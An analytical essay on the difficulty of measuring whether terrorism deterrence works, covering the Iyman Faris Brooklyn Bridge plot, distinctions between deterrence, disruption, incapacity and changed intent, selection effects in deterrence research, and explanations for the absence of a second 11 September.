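# Does deterring terrorism work? The problem of measurement and the stretching of the word "deterrence"

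## What does it mean to say that a terrorist was deterred?

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by making the likely harm to them, or the chance of failure, look too great. The idea has long been used in the study of crime, and during the Cold War it became the main explanation of how nuclear powers kept one another from attacking. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments and scholars have also applied it to terrorism, and officials often credit deterrence when an attack they feared does not come. But the absence of an attack does not show that deterrence was the reason.

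One example is al-Qaeda's plan to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge. In early 2002 Iyman Faris, a truck driver from Columbus, Ohio, met a senior al-Qaeda leader in Karachi, who talked about destroying a New York bridge by cutting its suspension cables and told Faris to find the tools. According to the Department of Justice's *Iyman Faris Sentenced for Providing Material Support to Al Qaeda* (2003), Faris went home in April, read about gas cutters and the bridge, and over the following months sent coded messages to Pakistan saying he had failed to get the equipment. Late in the year he went to New York to look at the bridge. He decided the plot was unlikely to succeed because of the bridge's "security and structure", and in early 2003 he sent the message "the weather is too hot". The FBI came for him that March. He pleaded guilty in May and was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

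ABC7 New York's *List of foiled terror attack plots in NYC since 9/11* describes Faris as "deterred, in part" by the police department's round-the-clock coverage of the bridge. CNN (2003) did report marked police cars on both sides of the bridge, but in the same broadcast structural engineers explained that the cables are very hard to burn through. Faris also had no cutter to burn them with. Anyone who calls him deterred is singling out the police from several possible reasons he didn't go ahead.

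### Costs, risks and benefits

The classic definition comes from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who in 1974 called deterrence "the persuasion of one's opponent" that the costs or risks of something he might do "outweigh its benefits" (quoted in Levy 2008, *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*). Glenn Snyder, who developed much of Cold War deterrence theory, used this element of persuasion to distinguish deterrence from defence. Deterrence influences an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces his capability to do harm. A locked door is defence if it keeps a burglar out, and deterrence if he sees the lock from the street and walks on.

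George also put the idea into a formula, which Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets out as a rough model. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage he expects to suffer, and B what he gains from the attack. Rearranged, the condition is p > B / (B + C + R). If the attack is worth exactly as much to him as he stands to lose, a chance of retaliation just above one half is enough. If it is worth nine times as much, the chance has to be above 90%.

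The formula assumes that retaliation wipes out the attacker's gain, so he collects B only if none comes. This fits a guard who stops the attack, since the attacker then suffers a loss and gains nothing, but it fits a prison sentence badly, because a bomber who goes to prison has still set off his bomb. He gets the benefit either way, so the expected punishment, p(C + R), has to exceed the whole of B to deter him. If he values the attack more than anything the defender could do to him, even certain punishment won't deter him.

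Snyder called these two routes *deterrence by punishment* and *deterrence by denial*. Punishment discourages an act by threatening to impose costs after it, and denial discourages an act by making it look likely to fail or to gain little. Van Ginkel (2015), in *The (In-)Effectiveness of "Deterrence" as an Instrument Against Jihadist Terrorist Threats*, gives the threat to prosecute internet companies that spread jihadist content as an example of punishment. The usual example of denial is a hardened target, but a government can also deny terrorists any political gain, even from an attack that goes as planned. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva count as denial a state's effort to convince terrorists that it will make no concessions.

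Snyder conceded that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between punishment and denial. The police cars at the bridge could have made Faris fear either failure or prison, because officers who caught him at the cables with a torch would have stopped his attack and also put him on the way to a long sentence.

Trager and Zagorcheva add two requirements. First, the costs must come, at least in some circumstances, from the deterrer itself. Otherwise any discouraging fact about the world would count as deterrence. Second, the deterrer must offer not to impose those costs if the group holds back. If a group expects the same air strikes whether or not it attacks, the strikes give it no reason to hold back.

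### Four conditions

Put together, these definitions yield four conditions that a case must meet before "deterred" is the right word for it.

1. The actor could have attacked.
2. It wanted to attack, or seriously considered it.
3. It held back by choice.
4. It made that choice because of what it expected the defender's threats or defences to do to its costs or chances.

The first condition, that the actor "could have attacked", requires only that he could have made an attempt, even a hopeless one. Someone who has a bomb but stays at home because he thinks the guards will catch him is a clear case of deterrence by denial, even if he is right about the guards. If he had no bomb and no way to get one, he could not have made an attempt, so he was not deterred.

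Faris does poorly on that first condition, but accounts differ on how poorly. Ashcroft (2003), in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, said that Faris had asked an acquaintance with technical knowledge about getting gas cutters, and the Justice Department says he tried and failed to get them. Mueller (2011), in *Case 8*, introduces a longer study of the plot by Drew Herrick, who writes at one point that Faris never sought the equipment and at another that he was "unable or unwilling" to acquire even a simple blowtorch. The distinction between unable and unwilling matters because, if he was unable, the police cars did not affect the outcome.

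The evidence for the second condition is better. Herrick thinks little of Faris's competence but does not doubt his dedication. Rediff's *US jails Kashmir-born terrorist* (2003) reported that Faris later told the court he had pleaded guilty only to fool the FBI and gather material for a book. The judge did not let him withdraw the plea. The third condition also seems to be met, because Faris gave up the bridge plot before anyone arrested him, even though, by Herrick's account, an FBI team had followed him to New York.

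Faris named two reasons for giving up, the police patrols and the bridge's thick cables, and only the patrols count as the defender's doing in the sense that Trager and Zagorcheva require. The police had stepped up patrols after a warning about the bridge, which Mueller traces in part to the interrogation of a captured al-Qaeda operative. The cables were there long before al-Qaeda existed. In ProPublica's *How the NYPD Overstated Its Counterterrorism Record*, a 2012 check of 14 plots that the city's police and their allies listed as thwarted, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen calls the blowtorch plan "akin to demolishing the Empire State Building with a firecracker". "Deterred, in part" is therefore about the most that the record supports, and even that assumes he could have found a cutter.

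### Disruption, incapacity and changed intent

An attack can fail to happen for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *Disruption* means stopping a plot already under way, for example by arresting the plotters. In August 2006 British authorities arrested a group of men whom prosecutors later charged with planning to blow up airliners bound for North America with liquid explosives. Three trials led to eight convictions. There was some question in court about how soon the men would have acted, but no threat had persuaded them to abandon the plot. The third condition fails because the police, not the men, decided that the attack would not happen. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, similarly argues that a state's military actions to defeat a group are not themselves deterrence. News of an arrest or a raid may still frighten someone else out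 of an attack, in which case that other person is the one deterred.

*Incapacity* is a lack of the people, money, skill or access needed to attack, whatever the cause, and *incapacitation* is causing that lack. In December 2012, federal prosecutors said that two brothers in Florida had plotted to blow up a New York landmark but were too broke to go through with it (Del Signore, 2012, *Florida Men Aspired To Bomb NYC But Couldn't Afford It, Feds Say*). On that account, nobody had to persuade the brothers that an attack wasn't worthwhile, and a little money might have been enough to make them dangerous. The distinction between incapacity and deterrence matters in practice because a deterred group can attack as soon as it stops believing the threat, whereas a group without means has to find some first.

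*Changed intent* means no longer wanting to attack, for reasons other than the defender's threats or defences. Clear examples are scarce because people who drop a plan seldom publish their reasons. One candidate is an alleged plot to release cyanide gas in the New York subway in 2003. According to ABC7 New York's list, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri called it off for "something bigger", and ProPublica found no evidence that any law enforcement agency had influenced the decision. American officials also doubted whether the plot was ever real. If it was, Zawahiri lost interest in this particular attack but not in violence generally. Anyone claiming deterrence or changed intent therefore has to specify which act the person gave up.

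A defender's threats can change a terrorist's intent, and that counts as deterrence. But from outside, a terrorist who has been scared off looks much the same as one who has simply lost interest, which is one reason deterrence is hard to prove.

### General and immediate deterrence

Scholars of international relations also distinguish deterrence by how close an attack is. *Immediate deterrence* aims to stop a particular attack that is being prepared. *General deterrence* aims to discourage potential attackers from starting preparations at all. The extra patrols on the Brooklyn Bridge come close to immediate deterrence, since the police were responding to a warning about that bridge. When Faris was sentenced, the federal prosecutor Paul McNulty announced that "severe punishment awaits those who assist terrorists", which is general deterrence because he was not addressing anyone in particular.

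The difference between immediate and general deterrence affects the second condition. In an immediate case there is a plotter who clearly wants to attack, and sometimes a coded message about the weather. When general deterrence is most successful, there is no plotter or message, because the person deterred never makes a plan. The condition then has to be loosened to require only that he would have seriously considered an attack without the threat. Patrick Morgan (2003), the political scientist who drew the distinction, argued in *Deterrence Now* that general deterrence deserved more attention than it was getting. It is also the kind that politicians most like to claim. When reporters challenged the figure of 14 stopped plots, Mayor Michael Bloomberg answered that the true number might be double or triple and that "we just don't know about it", according to ProPublica's *Bloomberg on NYPD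 Counter-Terrorism Record*.

Criminologists use "general" differently, contrasting it with *specific* deterrence (Tyler 2025). Specific deterrence is the effect of a punishment on the person who faces or suffers it, and general deterrence is its effect on other people who see what happened to him. Faris's 20-year sentence might keep him from trying again, which would be specific deterrence, and it might also make another truck driver with the same friends hesitate, which would be general deterrence. Neither effect concerns a plot already in preparation.

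### Why the question became pressing after 2001

For most of the Cold War few people asked whether terrorists could be deterred, and Sin dates the literature to the aftermath of 11 September 2001. A year after the attacks, President George W. Bush's administration wrote in its National Security Strategy, "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." If that was true, only slower or rougher methods remained, such as winning people over or hunting the plotters down. Trager and Zagorcheva found three arguments behind this pessimism: that terrorists are irrational, that people willing to die fear no punishment, and that a group with no "return address" offers nothing to retaliate against. They replied that terrorist groups mostly have ranked goals and choose their methods to suit them, whatever may be true of individual members. Parts of a group's support network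 are probably less committed than its bombers, and so easier to frighten off. Even the most committed groups have political aims, which a powerful state can threaten without knowing where anyone is hiding. RAND's *Deterrence* (2008) records that by 2006 a new edition of the strategy had reversed the administration's earlier position. Many scholars went further and widened the definition of deterrence itself. Others were never persuaded. In 2015 van Ginkel wrote that most academic authors rejected deterrence as an effective measure against terrorism, and she found it hard to imagine what would deter people who believe that paradise awaits them.

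## Why can an attack that never happened not simply be credited to deterrence?

Van Ginkel and the scholars she disagreed with were arguing about what terrorists are like, but it might seem simpler to look at what terrorists do. If attacks stop after a government makes threats or posts guards, those measures appear to have worked. Inside Science, for instance, has published the argument that deterrence is the most important effect of security, because terrorists are so seldom caught trying to smuggle a weapon or a bomb on board.

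The small number of bombers caught suggests that screeners are not stopping a steady stream of them. But screeners would also catch very few if hardly anyone wanted to bomb an aircraft, or if hardly anyone who wanted to could make a bomb. Writing down the steps that lead to an attack helps show which explanations a fact like this rules out.

### The steps before an attack

The number of attacks to expect in a given period is

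potential attackers × share willing × share capable × share who go ahead × share not foiled

Each share is a share of the people left after the previous step. The willing are those who would attack if nobody threatened them or guarded anything. The capable have the means to make an attempt, or could get them. Those who go ahead are not put off by the defender's threats and defences. The last factor is the share of attempts that the authorities fail to stop. A man who never begins to plot because he fears prison therefore counts as willing, and drops out at the fourth factor as someone deterred.

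Take a country with 100 potential attackers, and some invented numbers. A fifth of the 100 are willing, half of those are capable, and four-fifths of the capable go ahead, which makes 8 attempts. The police foil 4 of them and miss the other 4:

100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 attacks

A success rate of half may even be too high, since most real attempts fail or end in arrest, according to Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016). Now suppose there is only 1 attack the following year. Cutting any one of the last four factors to a quarter of its old value would produce that result.

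| What changed | Willing | Willing and capable | Attempts | Foiled | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Changed intent (willing: 0.2 to 0.05) | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Incapacity (capable: 0.5 to 0.125) | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deterrence (go ahead: 0.8 to 0.2) | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Disruption (not foiled: 0.5 to 0.125) | 20 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

(The half people are averages.) Governments know the number of attacks, in the last column, and usually have some idea of the number of foiled plots, in the column before it. The number of attacks is the same in all four cases, so governments can't use it to distinguish them. They can use the number of foiled plots to identify disruption, which has 7 while each of the other cases has 1. But they can't use it to distinguish changed intent, incapacity and deterrence, because all three reduce the number of people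 who try, leaving fewer plots for the police to foil.

The airport argument has the same problem. The small number of bombers caught at checkpoints is evidence against the idea that checkpoints stop attacks by catching them, but it doesn't favour deterrence over a shortage of people who want to bomb aircraft or know how. Disruption could still be part of the explanation, since the police may be arresting bombers at home, months before they would have reached a checkpoint.

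Counts of foiled plots can also mislead. Van Dongen (2015), in *The science of fighting terrorism*, points out that arrests may rise because the police have moved more officers onto terrorism or because there are more terrorists to arrest. If the 100 potential attackers became 200 and nothing else changed, foiled plots and successful attacks would both double from 4 to 8. The share of known attempts that the police stop is a better guide, because it stays at a half in that example but rises from a half to seven-eighths in the disruption row. The count also depends on what is classed as a foiled plot. New York's police and their allies listed Faris's abandoned bridge plan as thwarted. If the patrols did put him off, they recorded deterrence as disruption.

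Real measures seldom change only one factor. *Dealing with uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) uses the example of targeted killings. Killing a group's members may weaken its ability to mount attacks, but it may also enrage enough people to replace those killed. In the invented country, a campaign that halved the share of capable attackers and doubled the share of willing ones would leave the total at 4 attacks, and an observer might conclude that the campaign had no effect.

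Credit is also hard to divide when attacks fall for more than one reason. Suppose the share of people willing to attack halves because a grievance fades, and the share of those people who go ahead halves because of new guards. Attacks fall from 4 to 1. Without the guards there would have been 2 attacks, so the guards prevented 1. But if the grievance had not faded, the same guards would have cut attacks from 4 to 2, preventing 2. Both answers are correct, but they use different counterfactuals (accounts of what would have happened without the measure). A government that credits its guards with preventing all 3 attacks is wrong in either case.

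Some definitions combine categories that the table separates. Sin says that deterring terrorism as a tactic means manipulating an attacker's "decision and/or capability", which counts incapacity as deterrence. Under that definition, a government could truthfully say it had deterred more terrorists in a given year by weakening their capability, even if it hadn't changed anyone's mind.

### What silence is worth as evidence

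An observation supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first than under the second. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, with D for deterrence and I for incapacity:

P(D | silence) / P(I | silence) = [P(D) / P(I)] × [P(silence | D) / P(silence | I)]

If a year without attacks is equally likely under both explanations, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought incapacity twice as likely as deterrence before that year should still think so afterward.

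The table gives illustrative numbers. If attacks occur independently, any of the four changes, by lowering the average to 1 attack a year, gives a 37% chance of a year with none. At the old average of 4, the chance is about 2%. A year without attacks is therefore about 20 times as likely if one of the changes has happened as if nothing has. This is strong evidence that something changed, but it can't show which change happened because all four make such a year equally likely.

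Sweijs and Bertolini (2023), in *Dancing in the Dark*, call this the problem of the dog that didn't bark, after the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence helps to solve the crime. Holmes knew that there had been an intruder and that the dog barked at strangers, so he could infer that the dog knew the intruder. Deterrence is harder to infer from the absence of an attack, because the analyst doesn't know whether anyone considered one.

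The best-known example is the war that never happened between the United States and the Soviet Union. Many people credit nuclear deterrence, but *Deterrence and Cold War* gives a rival explanation, that memories of the Second World War restrained both sides. We would expect peace under either explanation, so the absence of war isn't enough to tell us which is right.

### When attacks are rare

In a country with 4 attacks a year, a quiet year at least shows that something has changed. The attacks that governments fear most are so rare that a quiet period often leaves even that in doubt. Suppose a country suffers one major attack a decade on average. The chance of an attack in any month is then 1 in 120, so the chance of a quiet month is 119 in 120. The chance of 120 quiet months in a row is (119/120)^120, or about 37%. More than a third of all decades would therefore be free of major attacks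 even if policy, intent and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose that a new policy cuts the rate to a quarter of its old level. The chance of a quiet decade rises to 78%. That is only about twice the chance if the policy did nothing, so someone who began with even odds that the policy works should end up at roughly two to one in its favor. The country would have to wait about 30 years for the chance of seeing no attacks at the old rate to fall to 5%, and few governments or terrorist groups stay the same for that long.

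This calculation treats attacks as independent, which favors the policy because attacks by one group often come close together. If the same country suffered its major attacks in pairs, with one pair every 20 years on average, 61% of its decades would be quiet.

The timing of new policies also makes their effects hard to judge. Governments tend to act after a bad spell, which is partly bad luck. If a country averages 4 attacks a year, then suffers 8 and responds with a crackdown, attacks will most likely fall back towards 4 whether or not the crackdown has any effect, and the government may credit it with halving them.

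Comparing the periods before and after a measure runs into this problem and several others. Van Um and Pisoiu discuss them as the "attribution problem", the difficulty of telling whether an effect comes from one policy, another policy, or something outside policy. Alex Wilner tracked the number and quality of attacks in Afghanistan before and after targeted killings, and they criticise his study for ignoring the other policies in force at the time. The same difficulty arises in Israel, which has used roadblocks, raids and a separation barrier at once. Van Um and Pisoiu add that a group may go quiet because its members are quarrelling or because it is saving its resources for a more elaborate attack.

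A rise in attacks is no easier to interpret, because a group in decline may launch a wave of attacks to show its members and the public that it isn't finished. Van Dongen gives the example of the Real IRA, an Irish republican splinter group, after the arrest of its leader, Mickey McKevitt. An analyst who took the wave as proof that British policy was failing would have been wrong, since the attacks were a sign of the group's decline.

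### The older dispute about states

Scholars of war were arguing about most of this before they began to study terrorism. Early deterrence theorists did little testing. From the 1970s, political scientists collected cases of crises between states and examined whether deterrent threats had worked. Several books of detailed case studies found that the threats had often failed, and concluded that the theory itself was wrong.

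Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that tests of this sort were "so biased as to be useless". Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) explain that when a crisis breaks out, general deterrence has already failed, since somebody has issued a challenge. A historian who studies only crises therefore misses the states that considered a challenge and decided against it. This can make deterrence seem not to work, just as door locks would seem not to work to someone who visited only burgled houses.

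Achen and Snidal discuss two statistical studies that included quiet cases by comparing large numbers of pairs of states, whether or not they were in a crisis. This introduces the opposite error, because many of the pairs had no quarrel in the first place. Achen and Snidal give a hypothetical example in which sharing a superpower ally appears to reduce a pair's chance of war by 10%, but half the pairs never had any hostile intentions. The whole effect must then come from the other half, where the reduction is 20%.

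For terrorism the dilution could be far worse, because most potential attackers are not willing and many of the willing are not capable. In the deterrence row of the table, attempts fall from 8 to 2 among 100 potential attackers, a drop of 6 percentage points. Among the 10 who were willing and capable, the share who go ahead falls from 80% to 20%, a drop of 60 points. A study of all 100 could easily miss this effect, even though the measure deterred most of those who would otherwise have attempted an attack.

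#### Which cases count

The next dispute was over a single set of data. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected crises in which one state threatened another and a third state stepped in to protect the target. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) reports that they counted deterrence as successful in 34 of 58 cases, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed much of the same history and accepted only 10 of the cases as attempts at deterrence, of which they counted at most 2 as successes.

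The two pairs of scholars agreed on the definition of deterrence but disagreed about what evidence showed that a case met it. Huth and Russett relied on behaviour, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that states move troops for many reasons, and excluded cases where they saw no sign that the challenger seriously intended to attack. They thought, for example, that Germany had never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that the Iraqi premier's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. These cases fail this report's condition that the actor wanted to attack. Others may fail because the actor was not able to. In *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990), Lebow and Stein note that Indonesia threatened to seize West Irian, the western part of New Guinea, before its generals thought they could manage an invasion, and that a political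 settlement came first.

Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, objected that documents revealing a leader's intentions are often missing, and that keeping only "serious" attackers biases the sample. The second objection is more damaging, because an attack is excellent evidence that the attacker was serious, whereas a state that wavered and backed off early may leave no war plans, orders or minutes, and so look as though it never meant its threats. A rule that demands proof of serious intent will therefore tend to keep the failures of deterrence and exclude the successes. But Lebow and Stein also had a point, because without some evidence of intent, every bluff that comes to nothing is counted as a success for deterrence.

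Even a well-documented crisis can be hard to classify as a success or failure of deterrence. Achen and Snidal mention the Quemoy crisis of 1958, over a small island that Taiwan held off the Chinese coast. One scholar counted it as a success, George and Smoke counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out as not acute enough. Huth and Russett counted the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 as a success, while George and Smoke counted it as a failure. Huth and Russett explain such differences by saying that the studies asked about different acts. The Soviet Union cut off the city but did not go to war over it. Sweijs and Bertolini find the same confusion in arguments about NATO and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, where deterrence looks like a failure if the aim was to protect Ukraine and a success if it was to keep the war from spreading.

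#### Why good threats can have a bad record

Fearon thought that both sides had missed that states choose whether to enter a crisis, partly by guessing how the defender will react. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home, so a state that only hopes for an easy gain will not challenge a defender who is likely to fight. The states that do challenge such a defender are therefore determined and hard to turn back.

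A made-up example shows how misleading the record can then become. Ten rivals want a piece of territory, with desire ranging from 1 to 10. Everyone expects defender A to fight, so only the rivals at 8, 9 and 10 challenge it. A then issues a strong warning that would turn back anyone below 9, so one challenger retreats and two attack. Hardly anyone expects defender B to fight, so every rival from 2 upwards challenges it. B's weaker warning turns back anyone below 7, so five of its nine challengers retreat and four attack. A data set of crises leaves out the rivals who never challenged, so in it B's warnings succeed 56% of the time and A's only 33%. But A deterred eight of the ten rivals in all, while B deterred six, and A suffered half as many attacks.

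The distortion comes from a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the cases we can observe are not typical of all cases. This effect also explains the gap between the two counts. Lebow and Stein excluded the cases with weak or doubtful threats. If Fearon is right, those are the cases in which opportunists were looking for easy gains and a warning was most likely to work, so excluding them should lower the success rate, and it did. Fearon supports this by comparing two crises. In 1903 Germany used gunships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor apparently thought it about as likely as not that Russia would fight for Serbia. Russia's mobilisation was a far more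 believable threat than Roosevelt's, but it failed because Germany had already taken the risk of Russian intervention into account.

Fearon picked his two cases to illustrate the theory, and two cases can't prove it. But the logic is hard to dispute, and it means that neither 34 out of 58 nor 2 out of 10 measures how well deterrence works in general. Signorino (2002) shows that researchers can't avoid this problem by claiming to describe only the crises in their sample. Ordinary statistical models can give wrong answers because they leave out each side's anticipation of the other, so *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar 2006) builds that anticipation into the model.

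Fearon also drew attention to the counterfactual. Lebow and Stein had put the question of what would have happened without the threat outside the scope of their analysis, but many of their exclusions depended on it, since saying that a state was never going to attack is a claim about what it would have done without a warning. Fearon added that the alternative to a successful threat need not be war. Without the warning, the weaker state might have given in to the challenger's demands, leaving the challenger no need to invade. A threat that prevented large concessions was useful even if it prevented no attack. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduced a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985, partly addresses this difficulty by adding compromise as a third outcome between success and failure.

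### What gets worse with terrorists

Researchers who study deterrence between states at least know who the potential attackers are. They can list every pair of states in the world, including those that have never threatened each other. Nobody has such a list for terrorists, so the first factor in the formula is unknown, as is the number of people who considered an attack and dropped the idea.

Terrorists' intentions are also harder to see than those of a state, which can't easily hide an army preparing to invade. Sweijs and Bertolini recall that American intelligence correctly read Russia's build-up around Ukraine in early 2022 as preparation for an attack, because medical and other support had moved up along with the combat troops. Two men planning an attack with a rented van leave much less to observe. Outsiders usually learn of a plot because the plotters carried it out or because the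 police caught them, and in most of those cases deterrence had failed. A plotter who loses his nerve and tells no one is missing from the record. Faris is a rare exception, and outsiders know his reasons only because the FBI found him anyway.

Fearon's selection effect probably applies to terrorism too, but more weakly. A terrorist who plots in secret can give up without the public embarrassment that half-hearted states avoid by staying out of crises. Still, preparing an attack takes time and money and risks arrest, so people who start preparing to attack a well-guarded target are likely to be more determined than average. Even if few of the plotters whom police catch near a guarded building were having second thoughts, we can infer little from that about the people who saw the guards and never started.

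Some difficulties are smaller for terrorism than for war. Wars and major crises are so rare that Huth and Russett found only 58 suitable cases, whereas some terrorist campaigns have produced enough small attacks to count month by month. The 37% problem is worst for the spectacular attacks that governments worry about most. It is also easier to agree on whether a bomb went off than on whether a diplomatic settlement amounted to a defeat.

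### Why "we can never know" does not follow

Claims about deterrence can still be tested, because the explanations predict the same number of attacks but differ on almost everything else. In the deterrence row of the table, 8 people who are willing and capable hold back, compared with an average of 0.5 in the rows for changed intent and incapacity. So captured letters, interviews or intercepted calls showing that able and willing people decided against an attack would favour deterrence. Evidence of many people who were eager but short of money or explosives would favour incapacity, since that row contains 17.5 people who are willing but not capable, against 2.5 in the row for changed intent.

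The explanations also lead to different predictions. If guards are deterring attackers, attacks should return when the guards visibly leave, but a group that has no bomb-maker will not attack whether or not guards are present.

Sweijs and Bertolini turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The analyst first names the exact act that the defender meant to deter. The analyst then looks for evidence that the opponent had a motive, the means and an opportunity, and held back after the deterrent effort began. A claim with no evidence of means or motive fails at this step. Finally, the analyst asks what would plausibly have happened without that effort if the world had otherwise been much the same. The procedure can't provide certainty, but it can show that some claims are much better than others.

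Sceptics who say that no attack happened because the terrorists were never capable of one need evidence of that incapacity, just as a government needs evidence to credit deterrence. A government's failure to prove that its threat worked doesn't prove that the threat was useless.

Researchers can also know that a measure works without knowing on whom. A trial can show that a vaccine prevents half of all infections, even though no doctor can identify a particular volunteer who would have fallen ill without it. Comparing attacks across similar places can work in much the same way if their protection differs for reasons unrelated to the danger they face. Van Um and Pisoiu, however, find no satisfactory remedy for the attribution problem so far among the several they examine, including statistical controls for rival explanations, tracing a measure's effects link by link, and comparisons with a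 counterfactual. They think researchers can, for now, speak only of plausibility. That seems right for simple before-and-after comparisons, but too pessimistic if applied to every possible study.

Some of the ignorance is due to lack of effort. CNA (2015), an American research organisation, judged that the United States had spent extraordinary sums on countering terrorism since 2001 but had put comparatively little effort into working out how to assess the results. Van Um and Pisoiu cite a 2006 review that looked at 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with information on whether any policy worked. Many more such studies existed by the time Van Um and Pisoiu wrote, but most covered Israel, Britain or the United States, and a few measures, such as targeted killings, received much of the attention.

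## Which explanation fits best when attacks really did stop?

The United States is one of the few countries researchers have studied at length, and they still disagree about why it has not suffered a second 11 September. The Red Sea is a useful comparison because attacks there have paused and resumed more than once. The Houthis, an armed movement that rules much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships there in November 2023. Each time they resumed, at least one explanation for the previous pause became harder to believe.

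### No second 11 September

The absence of another attack on the scale of 11 September may need less explanation than people assume. Brookings describes that attack as "an extremely rare event" that Washington treated as the start of a trend. The United States suffered one attack on that scale in the 32 years from 1970 to 2001. If that was the true rate and nothing changed afterwards, the chance of another 25 years without one was (31/32)^25, or about 45%. The true rate is probably lower, because ending the count in the year of the attack makes such attacks look more common than they are.

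Al-Qaeda's own record is harder to attribute to luck. Between August 1998 and September 2001 it bombed two American embassies in East Africa, attacked the destroyer *Cole* in Yemen with a boat full of explosives and carried out the 11 September attacks. If the group had kept up that pace of three major operations against the United States in 37 months, the chance of five years without a fourth would have been below 1%. The comparison is rough, because only one of the three took place on American soil. But jihadists kept bombing trains, buses and nightclubs in other countries while al-Qaeda's leaders failed to carry out a large attack in the United States, so something had probably changed there.

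The 2006 plot against airliners bound for North America showed, as Brookings points out, that al-Qaeda had not given up on killing large numbers of people in the air. Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up another, bound for Detroit, with a bomb in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009. Neither bomb exploded properly, and the people on board overpowered both men.

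These attempts also count against deterrence by punishment. By 2006 the United States had driven al-Qaeda out of its Afghan bases and killed or captured several of its commanders, yet the group was still planning to blow up multiple airliners at once. Retaliation did not deter the leadership, though it may have deterred some of the people who gave the group money or shelter.

Attackers could have stayed away from the United States because their strategy changed, even though they still wanted to kill Americans. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, volunteers could fight American soldiers without having to pass through US border controls, and according to Brookings, the war gave jihadists a powerful boost. This would be displacement, a shift of attacks to another place. It may explain part of the quiet in the mid-2000s, but not the quiet in 2002, before the invasion, or in the years after the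 troops went home at the end of 2011.

#### Guards, or a shortage of attackers?

Deterrence by denial fits better, at least for hijackings. After 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers who might once have waited for negotiations now had every reason to fight. Terrorists kept targeting aircraft, but they tried to blow them up and never again flew one into a building. Since making a bomb is harder than finding a knife, they most likely changed methods because they had little chance of taking a cockpit. But cockpit doors can't explain why so few people attacked the many places that had no protection.

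John Mueller, the political scientist who introduced Herrick's study of Faris, has argued since the mid-2000s that the simplest explanation is that there were few capable terrorists in the United States. Someone who wanted to kill Americans did not have to get past airport security, because shopping centres and crowded streets were open to anyone. If there had been many such terrorists, they would have attacked these places, but for years hardly anyone did.

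There were always some willing attackers. A married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, and one man shot dead 49 in an Orlando nightclub the following year. But no foreign organisation had sent them, and such attacks remained few for a country of more than 300 million people, so Mueller's argument still holds as a claim about the number and skill of attackers.

It remains unclear why capable terrorists were scarce. Border controls may be one reason. A recruit whom a consular officer turns down lacks access to the target, which is incapacity, while one who never applies because he expects a refusal counts as deterred.

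Al-Qaeda's losses are another possible explanation and fit the pattern of attacks well. The defeat of the Taliban sent al-Qaeda's leaders into hiding in Pakistan. Brookings says their control weakened there while affiliates in Iraq, Algeria and elsewhere grew. The 11 September operation had taken 19 hijackers, four of them trained as pilots, and years of preparation from a safe base. An organisation in hiding would struggle to repeat that, even while its followers could still bomb a train. Fear of retaliation might also put leaders off the largest attacks in particular, but the 2006 plot was very large.

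#### Failed and foiled plots

The main evidence for disruption is a dataset that Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson built to include the plots that most records of terrorism leave out. A Brookings publication that Crenshaw co-wrote infers from an original dataset of this kind that many jihadist attacks on Americans at home fail or are foiled. Only the foiled ones are evidence of disruption. Abdulmutallab got his bomb onto the plane and failed because it didn't work, whereas the police stopped the plotters of 2006 before they reached an airport.

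Some foiled plots might not have led to attacks even if the authorities had not intervened. In a number of American cases, an informant or undercover agent supplied the plotter with his weapon, usually a fake one. If he could never have found a real one, he was not capable of attacking, and counting his case as a foiled plot overstates the importance of disruption.

Anyone who credits disruption also has to explain why it worked after 2001 and not before. Brookings notes that disruption had foiled several plots in the summer of 2001, but the 11 September attacks still went ahead. The police and intelligence services probably did improve with far more money and attention, but a rising count of foiled plots isn't enough to show it.

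### Two plots that were never carried out

Iyman Faris, who abandoned a plot against the Brooklyn Bridge, is the usual American example of deterrence by denial. The account of his motives comes from the statement of facts attached to a guilty plea that he later tried to withdraw. Still, his coded message that the weather was "too hot" suggests he was worried more about police than about the thickness of the steel cables.

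Even if the patrols deterred him, without them he would most likely have been arrested or have reached the bridge with the wrong tools. He had no cutter, the cables were thick, and, if Herrick is right, FBI agents were already following him. A defender can therefore deter someone without preventing a successful attack, but New York's list of thwarted plots does not make this distinction.

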